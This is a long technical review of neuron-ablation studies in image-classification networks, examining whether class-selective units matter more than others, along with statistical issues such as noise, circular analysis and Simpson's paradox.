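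The negative correlation should be interpreted with care because it pools maps from all 11 layers. Selectivity rises with depth, and in all three networks deletions did more damage in early layers than in late ones. These trends would produce a negative correlation in the pooled data even if selectivity and damage were unrelated within every layer. When the researchers calculated the correlation layer by layer, the early layers accounted for most of the negative relationship. In the later layers, where class-selective units are most common, selectivity and damage were unrelated.

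Setting deleted units to zero may also have influenced the comparison. Consider a unit that outputs 5 for every picture. Its index is 0 and it carries no information, yet setting it to zero removes a constant input that the next layer was trained with, which could do considerable damage. Fixing the same unit at its average would change nothing. A highly selective unit is inactive for most pictures, so setting it to zero alters the network's response only to the few pictures that activate it. Deletion to zero may therefore exaggerate the importance of unselective units that are always active. Morcos and colleagues compared the two methods for cumulative ablation in random order, which does not settle whether the correlation with selectivity would remain if units were fixed at their averages.

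To check whether the result depended on their choice of index, they replaced it with mutual information. There were signs of a relationship between mutual information and damage in the earliest and latest layers of the CIFAR-10 network, but overall mutual information was a poor predictor too.

Finally, they compared selectivity with the sum of the absolute values of each filter's weights. Engineers who prune networks, removing filters to shrink them, had found that this sum predicts how much a filter matters. Barrett and colleagues also describe it as one of the best signals of a feature map's importance. If selectivity also predicts importance, the two measures should be positively correlated, but they were uncorrelated in the ImageNet network and negatively correlated in the CIFAR-10 network.

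That does not extend to individual weights. *Are the High-weight Neurons the Important Ones in Image Classification Neural Networks?* compared the largest 10% of weights with the 10% whose removal did the most damage. At most about a quarter of the weights in one group were also in the other, compared with the 10% expected by chance.

### What the two findings do and do not imply

Morcos and Barrett (2018) summarized the work for a general audience in *Understanding deep learning through neuron deletion*. They wrote that "cat neurons" are no more important than confusing neurons, and that networks which generalize well are harder to break. They listed these as separate findings, and the evidence supports them separately.

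The finding that good generalizers rely less on single units is about differences between networks, while the finding about selectivity is about differences between units in the same network. A network that generalizes well might lose a random tenth of its units without much harm, but the few units it does need might all be highly selective. A network that has memorized its training pictures might collapse after a handful of deletions, but its selective and unselective units might be equally important. Both networks would fit the first finding, but selectivity would be an excellent guide to a unit's importance in the first network and useless in the second. The description-length argument predicts only how many units a network uses, not which ones.

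The abstract of the 2018 paper connects the findings, suggesting that networks which generalize well reduce their dependence on single units by making them less selective. The support for this link comes from the batch normalization experiment, in which selectivity fell as robustness rose. That experiment tested one training technique on one dataset, and the technique also changed several other things.

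Morcos and colleagues also suggest in their discussion that highly selective units "may actually be *harmful*" to performance, but none of their deletions showed this. If deleting a unit does little damage, the unit is unimportant to the trained network, at least on its own. A unit is harmful only if deleting it improves the network, or if training without it would have produced a better one. The negative correlation on CIFAR-10 shows only that deleting selective maps tended to do less damage than deleting others. Morcos and colleagues acknowledge this and say that further work is needed. They also suggest that selective units may not be necessary for good performance, which deleting units from a trained network cannot test.

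This seemed to conflict with the 2017 paper that introduced network dissection, which reported that networks with more concept-selective units did better on a dataset of human actions. Morcos and colleagues reply that this study counted such units across networks of different sizes and depths. If a roughly constant share of units is selective, larger networks will have more selective units and may also perform better for other reasons. They add that the two studies are hard to compare directly because they used different data and different measures of selectivity.

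Morcos and Barrett also use "selective" and "interpretable" almost interchangeably. They sorted units only by how the units responded to different classes, so their experiments don't show that units interpretable in some other way are unimportant.

### Units that are both selective and active

Because the selectivity index is a ratio, a strongly active unit and a faint one can have the same score. If only the stronger unit matters to the next layer, sorting units by the index will mix important units with unimportant ones. *Much Easier Said Than Done* (Hayne, Suresh and colleagues, 2022) reports evidence of this mixing.

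Linear probes are a common tool for studying what a layer represents. A linear probe is a simple classifier that learns to predict a picture's class from a weighted sum of the activations of chosen units. If it succeeds, those units contain information about the class. Probes tend to pick out highly selective units, and researchers often treat those units as the ones the network uses. Hayne and colleagues tested that assumption by comparing how well a probe can predict the class from a group of units with what happens when those units are deleted.

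They used four networks already trained on ImageNet: AlexNet, VGG16, MobileNetV2 and ResNet101. For AlexNet they took 2,500 pictures from 50 classes, and for the others they used eight classes. For each class and each layer, they placed every unit on a chart according to two quantities:

- its selectivity, which they defined as the difference between its average activation for the target class and its average for other classes
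- its magnitude, meaning its average activation over all the pictures

They divided the chart into four strips by selectivity and each strip into four cells by magnitude. Each of the 16 cells held the same number of units, about 6% of the layer. They then trained a probe on each cell and, separately, set all the units in that cell to zero. To measure the damage, they ranked the network's 1,000 class scores for each picture and counted how many places the correct class fell.

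The probes did best on the units at both ends of the selectivity scale. Units that respond more to the target class than to others are informative, and so are units that respond less to it, since a weak response is also evidence of the class. But deleting the units that respond less to the target class had no effect on the network's ability to recognize it, so the network didn't seem to depend on the information the probes found there.

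The damage was concentrated in the cell whose units were both the most selective for the target class and the most active. In AlexNet and VGG16, few other cells mattered much, and the damage dropped sharply between this cell and its neighbours. In MobileNetV2 and ResNet101, deleting this cell still did the most damage, but other cells mattered too, and in MobileNetV2 highly active units were important more generally.

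The effect varied widely by class. When Hayne and colleagues deleted the most selective and active cell in AlexNet's third convolutional layer, the correct label for pictures of bookcases fell nearly 300 places in the network's ranking. For the junco, a small bird, no deletion in any layer lowered the correct label by more than 60 places, and the most damaging cell was in the last hidden layer.

Hayne and colleagues suggest that this explains why earlier studies found a weak link between selectivity and importance. Those studies sorted units by selectivity alone, so they averaged the strong effects of active selective units with the weak effects of less active ones. If this explanation is right, the 2018 result holds for the selectivity index but understates the importance of selective units in general.

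Their study differs from the original in several other ways, so it is hard to say how much of the disagreement this explains. They deleted groups of units instead of single ones, so a group could remove several copies of the same information at once. They also measured selectivity as a difference, which favours units with large activations. They measured damage by how far the correct class fell in rank, not by the loss of accuracy. If the correct class drops from first place to second, the network's answer becomes wrong, but if it drops from 50th to 350th, the answer was already wrong. An average fall of 300 places is therefore a severe disturbance, but it doesn't show how many answers changed. The damage score also covered only the target class, whereas Morcos and colleagues averaged over all classes.

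Activity is also not a fundamental measure of a unit's importance. Doubling a unit's output in a ReLU network and halving its outgoing weights leaves the network's computation unchanged, so the unit becomes twice as active but no more important. The magnitude of activity can be informative only because training happens to leave the units of a layer on roughly comparable scales.

### Newer networks and other predictors of damage

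Nobody appears to have repeated the 2018 experiment, with its selectivity index and single-unit deletions, on current architectures in 2025 or 2026. Researchers still cite the original as the standing result. For example, *Interpreting Speckle Effects Through Neuron Interventions* (2026) cites it and reports a similar mismatch for a visual feature. It identifies 36 neurons selective for speckle, a grainy image noise, but restoring them did not improve reconstruction.

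The closest recent successor uses a different measure of the information a unit carries. In *Task Relevance Is Not Local Replaceability*, Safaai, Landau and colleagues (2026) deleted 2,720 feature maps, one at a time, from three convolutional networks (ResNet-18, VGG-16 and MobileNetV2) trained on the 100 classes of CIFAR-100. For each map, they estimated how much information its average activation gives about the margin between the correct class's score and the highest score among the other classes. They also measured how well other maps in the same layer could replace it.

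When deleting a map raised the loss more than trivially, they replaced it with an estimate calculated from eight other maps in its layer. This helped in 84% of cases and typically reversed about two thirds of the increase in loss. A map can therefore be highly informative about the task and still be expendable, because other maps in its layer contain much of the same information.

Safaai and colleagues also removed many maps together and retrained the networks briefly. Choosing the maps by measures of the signal they take in and their overlap with neighbours preserved more accuracy than choosing them by task information, with an advantage of 6.6 to 10.1 percentage points on their summary score. The ordering was the same in a small trial with ConvNeXt-T, a more modern convolutional network. They also examined a vision transformer but deleted nothing from it. These results agree with the 2018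 finding that class information is a poor guide to importance, although replaceability does not strongly predict the damage from single deletions either. In a larger analysis, the measures of signal and overlap together explained only about 4% of the variation in damage within a layer, compared with 2.5% for the size of the weights.

In a network trained without labels, another kind of selectivity did predict the damage from deleting units. In *Localizing Memorization in SSL Vision Encoders*, Wang, Dziedzic and colleagues (2024) adapted the index of Morcos and colleagues to measure selectivity for single pictures instead of classes. Their version compares a unit's response to the training picture that activates it most with its average response to all the others. They applied it to a small ResNet that had learned to give matching outputs for altered copies of the same CIFAR-10 picture, and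 they measured how well a simple classifier could sort pictures using the network's output.

The intact network reached 70.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10. When Wang and colleagues set the 10% of units with the highest scores to zero, accuracy fell to 49.2%. It fell to 56.8% on average when they deleted a random 10%, and to 62.6% when they deleted the 10% with the lowest scores. The order was the same when they deleted 10% from every layer, so depth alone cannot explain the differences. Some of the difference may come from nearly inactive units, if those units received low scores, since deleting them would barely affect accuracy. Still, an index with almost the same formula as the 2018 one helped identify important units here, which suggests that the 2018 result may depend on how the network learned, on what the index compares, or on deleting units one at a time instead of in groups.

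Experiments on vision transformers confirm that some sets of units matter far more than others. *Granular Concept Circuits* (2025) traced groups of connected units that work together on a visual concept. Deleting these groups lowered accuracy by 33.85 percentage points, while deleting the same number of units at random lowered it by 0.81. The method picks units by their connections and joint behaviour, so we cannot tell from this result whether the important ones were class-selective.

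Removing a single part of a network can have little effect even when researchers chose that part for its clear meaning. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) used a second network to convert a classifier's activations into a large set of features, few of which are active at once. Each feature is a direction across many units and is often easier to interpret than a single unit. Suppressing any one of eight selected features never changed the predicted aircraft. Suppressing a feature only at the spot where it was most active lowered the correct class's score by just 0.007 on average.

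Most of these experiments averaged the damage over all classes, which can hide a serious loss in one of them. If one of ImageNet's 1,000 classes depended entirely on a single unit, deleting that unit could make the network fail on every image of that class but lower overall accuracy by only 0.1 percentage points. *Discovering Functionally Selective Brain Regions with a Deep Topographic Multimodal Model* (2026) found uneven damage across broader categories. Suppressing the 10% of units in a vision encoder that were most selective for faces reduced face identification almost to zero but left recognition of bodies, scenes and objects largely intact.

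## What deleting a unit does to individual classes

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, repeated the single-unit deletions and looked at each class separately, because an average over all classes can hide effects on individual ones. They agreed with Morcos and colleagues that a unit's class selectivity is a poor guide to how much deleting it lowers overall accuracy, but found it a fairly good guide to how much the deletion hurts the worst-affected class.

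They trained AlexNet and the 18-layer ResNet18 on ImageNet, which has photographs of 1,000 classes of object, and Places, which has photographs of 365 classes of scene such as "bedroom" or "waterfall". To delete a unit, they set its incoming weights and its bias (a constant added to the weighted sum) to zero, so that it output zero for every image. They did not retrain the network afterwards. For each deletion, they recorded the overall accuracy drop, the class accuracy drop for every class, and the largest class accuracy drop.

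### How a 23-point loss disappears in the average

Their main example is a unit in the fifth and last convolutional layer (conv5) of the AlexNet trained on Places. The images that activate it most strongly show beds. Deleting the unit lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 percentage points on youth hostels and by 15 on bedrooms.

Every class has the same number of test images, so the overall drop is the average of the class drops. A loss of 23 points in one of 365 classes lowers overall accuracy by 23/365, or 0.06 points. Adding the loss for bedrooms brings this to 38/365, or 0.10 points, about half of the overall drop of 0.2. Both accuracies are rounded, so the true share could be well above or below half. The other 363 classes lost about 0.1 points each on average.

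Other units showed the same pattern. Deleting a unit that responds to waterfalls lowered accuracy on the waterfall class by 50 points and also reduced it for fountains and hot springs. In the AlexNet trained on ImageNet, a unit that responds to signs and lettering on a white background mattered for classifying ambulances, tow trucks and pop bottles. A few classes improved slightly after each deletion, but Zhou and colleagues found no meaningful connection between those classes and the deleted unit.

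These examples were chosen for illustration, but large losses were common in conv5 of the Places network. For more than half of its units, deletion lowered accuracy on at least one class by more than 10 points, although no single deletion lowered overall accuracy by as much as one point.

The researchers also deleted several units one after another, choosing at each step the unit whose removal most reduced accuracy on one class. Averaged over all classes, accuracy on the target class fell by about 28 points after five deletions and by more than 40 after ten. The intact network averages about 50%, so ten deletions leave a typical class close to 10%. Deleting the same number of randomly chosen units made almost no difference.

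### Why selectivity predicts one kind of damage and not the other

Zhou and colleagues found that deleting more selective units from this network tended to cause smaller drops in overall accuracy, as in the earlier experiments, but larger drops in accuracy on the worst-affected class.

Ranking units by overall accuracy drop can give a different order from ranking them by their largest drop on any one class. Suppose that deleting a broadly tuned unit lowers accuracy on each of the 365 classes by 1 point, while deleting a selective unit lowers accuracy on one class by 23 points and doesn't affect the others. The broad unit has the larger overall drop, at 1 point compared with about 0.06, but the selective unit has the larger drop on a single class, at 23 points compared with 1.

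Setting a selective unit to zero affects only the few classes that activate it, so part of this result follows from the method itself. The experiment was still needed to find out whether the damage to those classes is large.

Class correlation and concept overlap also predicted the largest class drop. Class correlation is how closely a unit's activation tracks the probability that the network gives to a class. Concept overlap is the score that network dissection uses to match units with visual concepts such as "bed" or "wheel". Concept overlap was the weaker predictor, and the researchers took this to mean that units matching a concept contribute to many classes. The sum of the absolute values of a unit's weights predicted both kinds of damage.

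Leavitt and Morcos point out that deleting a unit does not always hurt the unit's preferred class most. To test how well the most affected class can be predicted, Zhou and colleagues trained AlexNet on Places five times from different random starting weights. They fitted a simple classifier to the conv5 units of three of the networks to predict which class would suffer most from a unit's deletion, then tested it on the units of the other two. The classifier was right for 38.1% of units when it used their selectivity for each class, 38.3% with class correlation and 38.7% with concept overlap.

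Guessing at random among 365 classes would be right about 0.3% of the time. Always naming the most frequently damaged class would be right more often, so it would be a fairer comparison, but 38% still suggests a real connection between what a unit responds to and which class needs it. The two networks have 512 conv5 units in total, so the percentages for the three properties correspond to 195, 196 and 198 correct predictions. These differences are too small to rank the properties.

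The connection holds across networks, but the way classes depend on individual units may not. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) trained 20 small networks and deleted each of the 20 units in the first hidden layer in turn. For some classes, the damage depended heavily on which unit was deleted, while for others it was more even. The classes with uneven damage differed from network to network.

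### How much of the largest drop is noise

The largest of 365 measurements will tend to be large even if a deletion has no real effect on any class. Deleting a unit always changes some predictions, and in one class or another more of those changes will be for the worse by chance. Zhou and colleagues report 200 test images per class for Places and only 50 per class for ImageNet, so chance could matter a good deal.

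Standard formulas give a rough estimate of the sampling error in a network's accuracy. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) presents them for language models, but they apply to any test with right and wrong answers. They treat the test images as a random sample from all the images that could have been used. If a network gets a share *p* of *n* images right, the standard error of its accuracy is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). At 50% accuracy, the standard error is 3.5 percentage points with 200 images and 7.1 with 50.

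A deletion experiment does better than that, because it tests the network on the same images before and after. Images that get the same result both times add nothing to the measured drop. Let *g* be the share of images that go from right to wrong and *h* the share that go from wrong to right. The measured drop is *g* − *h*, and Miller's formula for paired comparisons becomes approximately

√{ [ *g* + *h* − (*g* − *h*)² ] / *n* }

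Suppose that deleting a unit has no real effect on any class's accuracy, but turns 2% of answers in each class from right to wrong and another 2% from wrong to right. With 200 images per class, the standard error of the change in a class's accuracy is 1.4 points, and the largest change among 365 classes will typically be about three standard errors, or 4 points. With 50 images per class, as on ImageNet, the standard error is 2.8 points, and the largest change among 1,000 classes will typically be slightly more than three standard errors, or 9 to 10 points.

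By this estimate, the youth hostel result is not due to chance. If every changed answer went from right to wrong, a 23-point drop measured on 200 images has a standard error of 3 points and a 95% interval of about 17 to 29. The share of conv5 units whose deletion lowers some class's accuracy by more than 10 points is less certain. Chance alone probably could not produce a 10-point drop on Places, but it could easily push a true drop of 8 points past 10, so the share is probably somewhat too high. On ImageNet, noise alone might produce a largest drop of 10 points. The size of the test set is also uncertain. A later paper by some of the same researchers gives 100 validation images per class for Places365, which would make the largest chance result in the example about 6 points.

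Choosing the worst result and then reporting its size on the same data is a form of circular analysis (Makin and Orban de Xivry, 2019, *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for*). Results that noise has inflated are more likely to be chosen. Makin and Orban de Xivry recommend choosing the result on one set of data and measuring its size on another.

The step-by-step deletions are more exposed to this problem than the single ones. At each step, the procedure tries every remaining unit and keeps the one that most damages the target class on the test images. Under the same assumptions as before, picking the worst five of 256 useless units could produce an apparent loss of about 16 points if their effects added up. If only 1% of answers changed with each deletion, the loss would be about 8 points. Comparing with randomly chosen units does not correct for this, because those units were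 not chosen for the damage they did. The comparison shows that a class can lose a few random units without harm, but not how much of the 28 points would remain on new images.

### Deleting random directions instead of units

A second control deals with the noise more directly, although Zhou and colleagues designed it to test whether the damage to particular classes was specific to removing units or would follow from removing any direction in the layer.

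They applied a random rotation to the layer's activations, which replaces the original units with an equal number of random directions at right angles to each other. Setting one new coordinate to zero deletes that direction, and reversing the rotation returns the activations to a form the next layer can use. Without a deletion, the two rotations cancel and the network's answers stay the same.

Suppose a layer has two units. The first responds to beds and has an activation of 10, and the second has an activation of 0. Deleting the first unit changes the activations from (10, 0) to (0, 0), which removes the bed signal. Deleting the direction halfway between the two units changes them to (5, −5), so the first unit keeps half the signal. In a layer of 256 units, a random direction has on average only 1/256 of its squared length along any one unit, so deleting it barely affects that unit.

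In conv5 of AlexNet and the last group of layers in ResNet18, deleting units caused larger drops in accuracy on individual classes than deleting random directions. Deleting units also reduced overall accuracy more, but the difference was visible on a graph only when magnified a thousandfold. Class information in these layers is therefore more concentrated along single units than along random directions.

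The researchers took the largest class drop for random directions in the same way as for units, so the comparison also gives a rough idea of the noise. If the large drops came only from picking the worst of many classes, deleting random directions should have produced them too. This doesn't fully rule out noise, because a deletion that changes more predictions produces more of it. Units also differ greatly in how active they are, while random directions mix all the units and so vary less. The most active units could top the ranking partly for that reason. Still, noise is unlikely to explain drops of 15 to 50 points that affect bedrooms when a bed unit is deleted and waterfalls when a waterfall unit is deleted.

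*What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?* (Hooker et al., 2019) used a stricter statistical test, training 30 ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet for every setting to check whether removing weights during training changed each class by more than chance. With half the weights removed, average accuracy fell only from 76.7% to 75.9%, but 170 of the 1,000 classes changed significantly relative to the average, compared with about 50 expected by chance. The test flagged 68 classes with 30% of the weights removed and 637 with 90% removed. The losses were larger and more concentrated than the gains. These networks could adapt to the missing weights during the rest of training, so the numbers don't carry over to deleted units, but they confirm that average accuracy can stay nearly steady while some classes get substantially worse.

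### The few units that a class depends on

Two years later, some of the same researchers avoided the circularity in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2020). They took a VGG-16 trained on the 365 classes of Places, deleted the 512 units in its last convolutional layer one at a time, and ranked them by how much each deletion lowered accuracy on a given class in the training images. Then they deleted sets of units and measured the drop in accuracy on images the network had not seen in training.

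For the class "ski resort", the four most important units responded to snow, mountains, houses and trees. The intact network told ski resorts from all other scenes with 81.4% accuracy, with the two groups weighted equally so that guessing would score 50%. Accuracy fell to 64.0% without those four units and close to 50% without the top 20.

| Units left in the layer | Telling ski resorts from other scenes | Accuracy over all 365 classes |
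|---|---|---|
| All 512 | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| All except the top 20 | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| Only the top 20 | 77.7% | 2.1% |

The network's ability to recognize ski resorts falls more than the scores in the middle column suggest, because each score averages the share of ski resorts that the network recognizes and the share of other scenes that it correctly rejects. If the network almost never mistakes another scene for a ski resort, a score of 81.4% means that it recognizes about 63% of ski resorts, and a score of 53.5% means about 7%.

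The bottom row is more surprising. When Bau and colleagues kept only the 20 most important units for ski resorts and deleted the other 492, the network lost nearly all of its ability to classify scenes in general, but its score for ski resorts fell by only 3.7 points. Across the 365 classes, deleting the 20 most important units for a class reduced its score to 53.0% on average, while deleting all the others lowered it by only 3.6 points. For ski resorts, removing some of the least important units even improved the score.

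Within this layer, recognizing a class depends on about 4% of the units, and those units alone are nearly enough. The researchers ranked the units on one set of images and tested them on another, so lucky selection cannot explain the damage. This evidence is stronger than that from the earlier step-by-step deletions and supports the same conclusion.

Classes share units. The top-four lists for the 365 classes contain 1,460 places, and there are only 512 units to fill them, so the average unit appears in nearly three lists. The units that appeared in the most lists also best matched a visual concept people could name, while units that mattered to only one class, or to none, were harder to interpret. A snow unit, for example, can help identify ski resorts and several other wintry scenes, and each class depends on a different combination of such units.

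This is feature selectivity, which the selectivity index barely distinguishes from class selectivity when there are hundreds of classes. Bau and colleagues ranked units by the damage from deleting them, not by the index, so their result shows that each class relies on a few units, but not that those units have the highest class selectivity.

### Small losses for one class, small gains for others

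If deleting a unit hurts the class it prefers and slightly helps the rest, overall performance may improve. Kanda, Sasaki and colleagues (2020) reported this in *Deleting object selective units in a fully-connected layer of deep convolutional networks* for AlexNet and VGG-19, both trained on ImageNet. They worked mainly on the first two fully connected layers, fc6 and fc7, which have 4,096 units each. They deleted one unit at a time and recorded the percentage change in the network's loss, which depends on the probability the network gives to the correct class.

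In fc6, the correlation between selectivity and the rise in loss was −0.43 for AlexNet and −0.32 for VGG-19, so more selective units were less important overall. In fc7, the correlations were close to zero, at −0.09 and −0.10. A measure of sparseness gave similar results.

Each of these correlations uses units from a single layer, so the rise in selectivity with depth, which complicated the pooled result on CIFAR-10, can't explain them. Morcos and colleagues had found no relationship within the later layers of their networks. Kanda and colleagues suggest that differences in design or training may explain the disagreement, but they did not test this.

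Deleting some of the selective units lowered the loss. To find out why, the researchers examined the 597 units in AlexNet's fc6 that had above-median selectivity and whose deletion reduced the overall loss. Deleting a unit raised the loss for its preferred class by a median of 0.000196 on their measure and lowered it for the other classes by 0.000138. The researchers concluded that selective units help their own class and interfere with the others.

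The loss for the other classes was almost certain to fall, because the researchers had picked units whose deletion reduced the overall loss, and 999 of the 1,000 classes count as "other". The rise in loss for the preferred class is more informative because it did not follow from the selection. It is evidence that even units that look harmful on average do something useful for one class, although the effects are tiny.

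The choice of images also limits what the experiment can show. Kanda and colleagues used only the five images of each class that the networks recognized best. AlexNet classified 99.4% of these correctly, compared with 56.5% of the full set, so there was hardly any room for its accuracy to improve. The changes in loss mostly reflect small changes in confidence in answers that were already right. A unit might matter much more for difficult images, where a small change in the scores can change the answer. The paper's title refers to better classification performance, which in the single-unit experiments means a slightly lower loss on easy images.

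The researchers deleted many units at once to vary the proportions of selective and unselective units in a layer, counting a unit as selective if its index was above the layer's median. The correct class was among the network's top five answers more often when the layer kept a mixture than when it kept only one kind. This suggests that selective units do more than interfere, because otherwise a layer of only unselective units should have worked best.

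The researchers acknowledge that the units they call non-selective are only relatively so. The median selectivity index in AlexNet's fc6 was 0.90, and their example of a non-selective unit scored 0.71, which means it responded about six times as strongly to its top class as to the others on average. The result therefore favours a mixture of more and less selective units, but does not show how a layer of truly unselective units would perform.

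### Deleting groups of selective units

Later studies have mostly deleted whole groups of units that respond most strongly to the same kind of thing, and have found heavier and more specific damage. Prince, Alvarez and Konkle (2024), in *Contrastive learning explains the emergence and function of visual category-selective regions*, used an AlexNet trained on ImageNet pictures without their labels. They added a simple classifier on top to measure how well the network's output distinguished the 1,000 classes. Using a separate set of pictures, they identified units that responded selectively to faces, bodies, scenes or written words, then silenced all the units of one kind throughout the network.

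ImageNet has no class called "face", so it was not obvious in advance which classes would be most affected by silencing the face units. Accuracy fell most for several breeds of dog and for objects that tend to appear with people, such as seat belts and cradles. For the ten worst-affected classes, the share of pictures with the correct answer among the top five fell by 53.2 points. Silencing the scene units raised that share by 2.4 points for the same ten classes. Prince and colleagues identified the ten classes with one set of images and measured the damage with another, which avoids the circularity in the earlier work.

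How strongly a class activated a group of units in the intact network also partly predicted how much accuracy the class lost when that group was silenced. Stronger activation went with larger losses, with an average correlation of −0.57 between activation and change in accuracy. When random groups of the same size were silenced, the damage varied little between classes and the correlation was close to zero.

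Raising the activity of selective units can have the opposite effect to silencing them. *Discovering Functionally Selective Brain Regions with a Deep Topographic Multimodal Model* pushed 15% of the face-selective units in its multimodal model towards their response to faces, and the model then reported a face for nearly every picture, whatever it showed.

Deleting units does not always harm the classes they prefer. In the audio model studied in *What Do Neurons Listen To?* (2026), silencing 22 neurons shared by angry and happy speech lowered accuracy on those two emotions more than silencing random neurons did. But silencing 26 neurons shared by classical music and jazz mainly improved recognition of country and pop, apparently because the model had relied too heavily on those neurons.

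### Training techniques that spread class information

How much a class depends on single units also varies with how the network is trained. Zhou and colleagues compared their AlexNet for Places with two variants. One had batch normalization on all five convolutional layers and reached similar accuracy. The other had channel dropout on conv5, which silenced a random half of that layer's feature maps in each training batch. Its accuracy was 2% lower.

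Batch normalization and channel dropout both reduced the largest drop in accuracy that deleting a unit caused for any one class. The batch normalization result fits Morcos and colleagues' finding that it lowers the selectivity of feature maps. Channel dropout had a much stronger effect, which extended to all the units in conv5. It also greatly reduced the number of units that matched a nameable visual concept.

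This is consistent with the earlier finding that dropout protects a network only up to the rate used in training. A network trained with half of its conv5 maps dropped should be little affected by losing one. The protection did not extend to conv4, the layer below, which had no dropout. Deleting single units there hurt the worst-affected class more than it did in the original network. Discouraging the network from concentrating class information in conv5 seems to have shifted some of that concentration to conv4.

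## Why layer, redundancy and joint coding change the answer

Deleting a highly selective unit does little harm in some experiments and considerable harm in others, partly because the damage also depends on the rest of the network. It depends on which layer the unit is in, whether other units carry the same information, and whether the unit's output is useful only when combined with the outputs of other units.

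### Pooling layers can reverse a correlation

To see how much the layer matters, Amjad and colleagues ranked the same units both across the whole network and within each layer. They trained fully connected networks on MNIST, FashionMNIST (clothing pictures in the same format) and CIFAR-10. The MNIST and FashionMNIST networks had two hidden layers of 100 units each, and the CIFAR-10 networks had four, with 250, 500, 250 and 500 units. They averaged results over 50 copies of each network with different random starting weights, or 35 copies for CIFAR-10. Some networks used ReLU and others used the sigmoid, an S-shaped function with outputs between 0 and 1. Some were trained with dropout, some with dropout and batch normalization, and some with weight decay, which penalizes large weights.

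They scored every unit by its mutual information with the class, its Kullback-Leibler selectivity, and its entropy, which measures how much the unit's on-off response varies regardless of class. Then they deleted units cumulatively, starting from the bottom or the top of each ranking, and compared the damage with deletion in random order. If a score tracks importance, deleting low-scoring units first should do less damage than random deletion, and deleting high-scoring units first should do more. They deleted units cumulatively because their networks had far more units than necessary, so losing a single unit rarely changed anything.

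In the MNIST networks, ranking units from both hidden layers together by mutual information and deleting the least informative first did more damage than deleting units at random. The difference was small in networks trained with weight decay and large in those trained with dropout. Ranking by Kullback-Leibler selectivity did slightly better than random deletion, but this advantage disappeared on FashionMNIST and with sigmoid units.

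The likely cause is that mutual information rises with depth. In the networks trained with dropout, most first-layer units scored lower than any second-layer unit. Deleting the lowest-scoring units first therefore removed nearly the whole first layer before reaching the second, and accuracy collapsed as the number of deleted units approached 100, the size of the first layer. Second-layer units may be more informative, but they compute nothing useful without inputs from the first layer.

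Ranking each layer separately changed the result. In the first layer of the FashionMNIST networks trained with weight decay, deleting low-scoring units did less damage than random deletion and deleting high-scoring units did more, whichever score the researchers used. In the second layer, deleting the units with the most mutual information or the highest Kullback-Leibler selectivity did the most damage, while deleting the 50 lowest-ranked units made almost no difference. However, deleting the units with the lowest Kullback-Leibler selectivity first in that layer was worse than random deletion. The ReLU networks for MNIST and CIFAR-10 showed the same general pattern.

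Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox. A relationship that holds within every group can vanish or change sign when the groups are pooled. Six imaginary units are enough to produce it, if "importance" means the percentage points of accuracy lost when a unit is deleted:

| Layer | Selectivity | Importance | Selectivity rank | Importance rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.1 | 5 | 1 | 4 |
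| First | 0.2 | 6 | 2 | 5 |
| First | 0.3 | 7 | 3 | 6 |
| Second | 0.7 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| Second | 0.8 | 2 | 5 | 2 |
| Second | 0.9 | 3 | 6 | 3 |

Within each layer, the more selective unit is always the more important one, so Spearman's correlation is 1. For all six units together, the two ranks differ by 3 every time. With *n* units and rank differences *d*, the correlation is

1 − 6Σ*d*² / [*n*(*n*² − 1)] = 1 − (6 × 54) / (6 × 35) = −0.54

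The negative number comes entirely from the difference between the layers, since the first layer is less selective and more important. Deleting the three least selective units would remove the whole first layer.

### How much of the disagreement this explains

Amjad and colleagues argue that the paradox reconciles their results with those of Morcos and colleagues, who found that selectivity was a poor guide to importance, but it explains at most part of the conflict. If combining units from different layers caused the whole conflict, Morcos and colleagues should have found positive correlations within individual layers. Instead, they found a negative correlation in early layers and none in later ones. Kanda and colleagues also found a negative correlation within a single layer of AlexNet, which combining layers cannot explain.

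Batch normalization may account for some of the remaining difference. The convolutional networks in the 2018 experiments used it, and when Amjad and colleagues added it to their own networks, together with dropout, the link between score and damage became unclear. Those networks withstood random deletion better, and choosing which units to delete by their scores made little difference. The link was also very weak in networks with sigmoid units. So the finding of a positive relationship within layers is limited to fully connected ReLU networks without batch normalization. But standard AlexNet has no batch normalization either, so batch normalization cannot explain the negative correlation that Kanda and colleagues found.

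The MNIST network, a fully connected ReLU network without batch normalization, is the best candidate for Simpson's paradox in the 2018 work. Its correlation between class selectivity and importance was close to zero when pooled across layers. Morcos and colleagues published layer-by-layer results only for their convolutional networks, so a positive relationship within the MNIST network's layers could have gone unnoticed.

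Some of the positive results within layers may also be weak evidence about selectivity. In the third hidden layer of the CIFAR-10 networks, only about 70 of the 250 units seemed to be active. Deleting those 70 left the network unable to classify anything, while deleting all the others had a negligible effect. Any score that separated active units from inactive ones would seem to predict importance very well in that layer, even if it could not rank the active units correctly.

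Convolutional networks provide better evidence that looking within layers matters. Hayne and colleagues found that deleting units that were both selective and active did the most damage, and they argue that this pattern would disappear if they pooled layers. Their selectivity measure is a difference between average activations, not a ratio, and it is typically higher for units in early layers than in late ones. The selectivity index shows the opposite trend, but ranking the whole network's units by either measure would mostly sort them by layer.

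The distortion also depends on which layers a network relies on most, and these are not always the early ones. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* deleted groups of similar filters from each convolutional layer of a VGG-19 trained on ImageNet, and accuracy fell most when the filters came from two of the deeper layers. In such a network, pooling units across layers could make selectivity look more useful than it is, because the deeper layers would tend to be both more selective and more important.

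### Units that can stand in for each other

Amjad and colleagues illustrate redundancy with two units that give the same output for every picture. Suppose a network sorts equal numbers of cat and dog pictures, and both units output 1 for every dog and 0 for every cat. The network answers "dog" if the two outputs add up to more than 0.5.

Both units have a perfect selectivity index, and each supplies the full 1 bit of information about the class. Deleting either unit alone lowers the sum for a dog from 2 to 1, which is still above 0.5, so every answer stays correct. Deleting both makes the network output "cat" every time, and accuracy falls from 100% to 50%.

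Deleting a unit can cause errors even if the unit has a duplicate. If the network required the two units' sum to exceed 1.5 to classify an image as a dog, deleting either unit would make it classify every dog as a cat, although the surviving unit would still carry the information. Amjad and colleagues point out that one duplicate can always replace the other if its outgoing weights are adjusted. Ordinary ablation leaves those weights unchanged.

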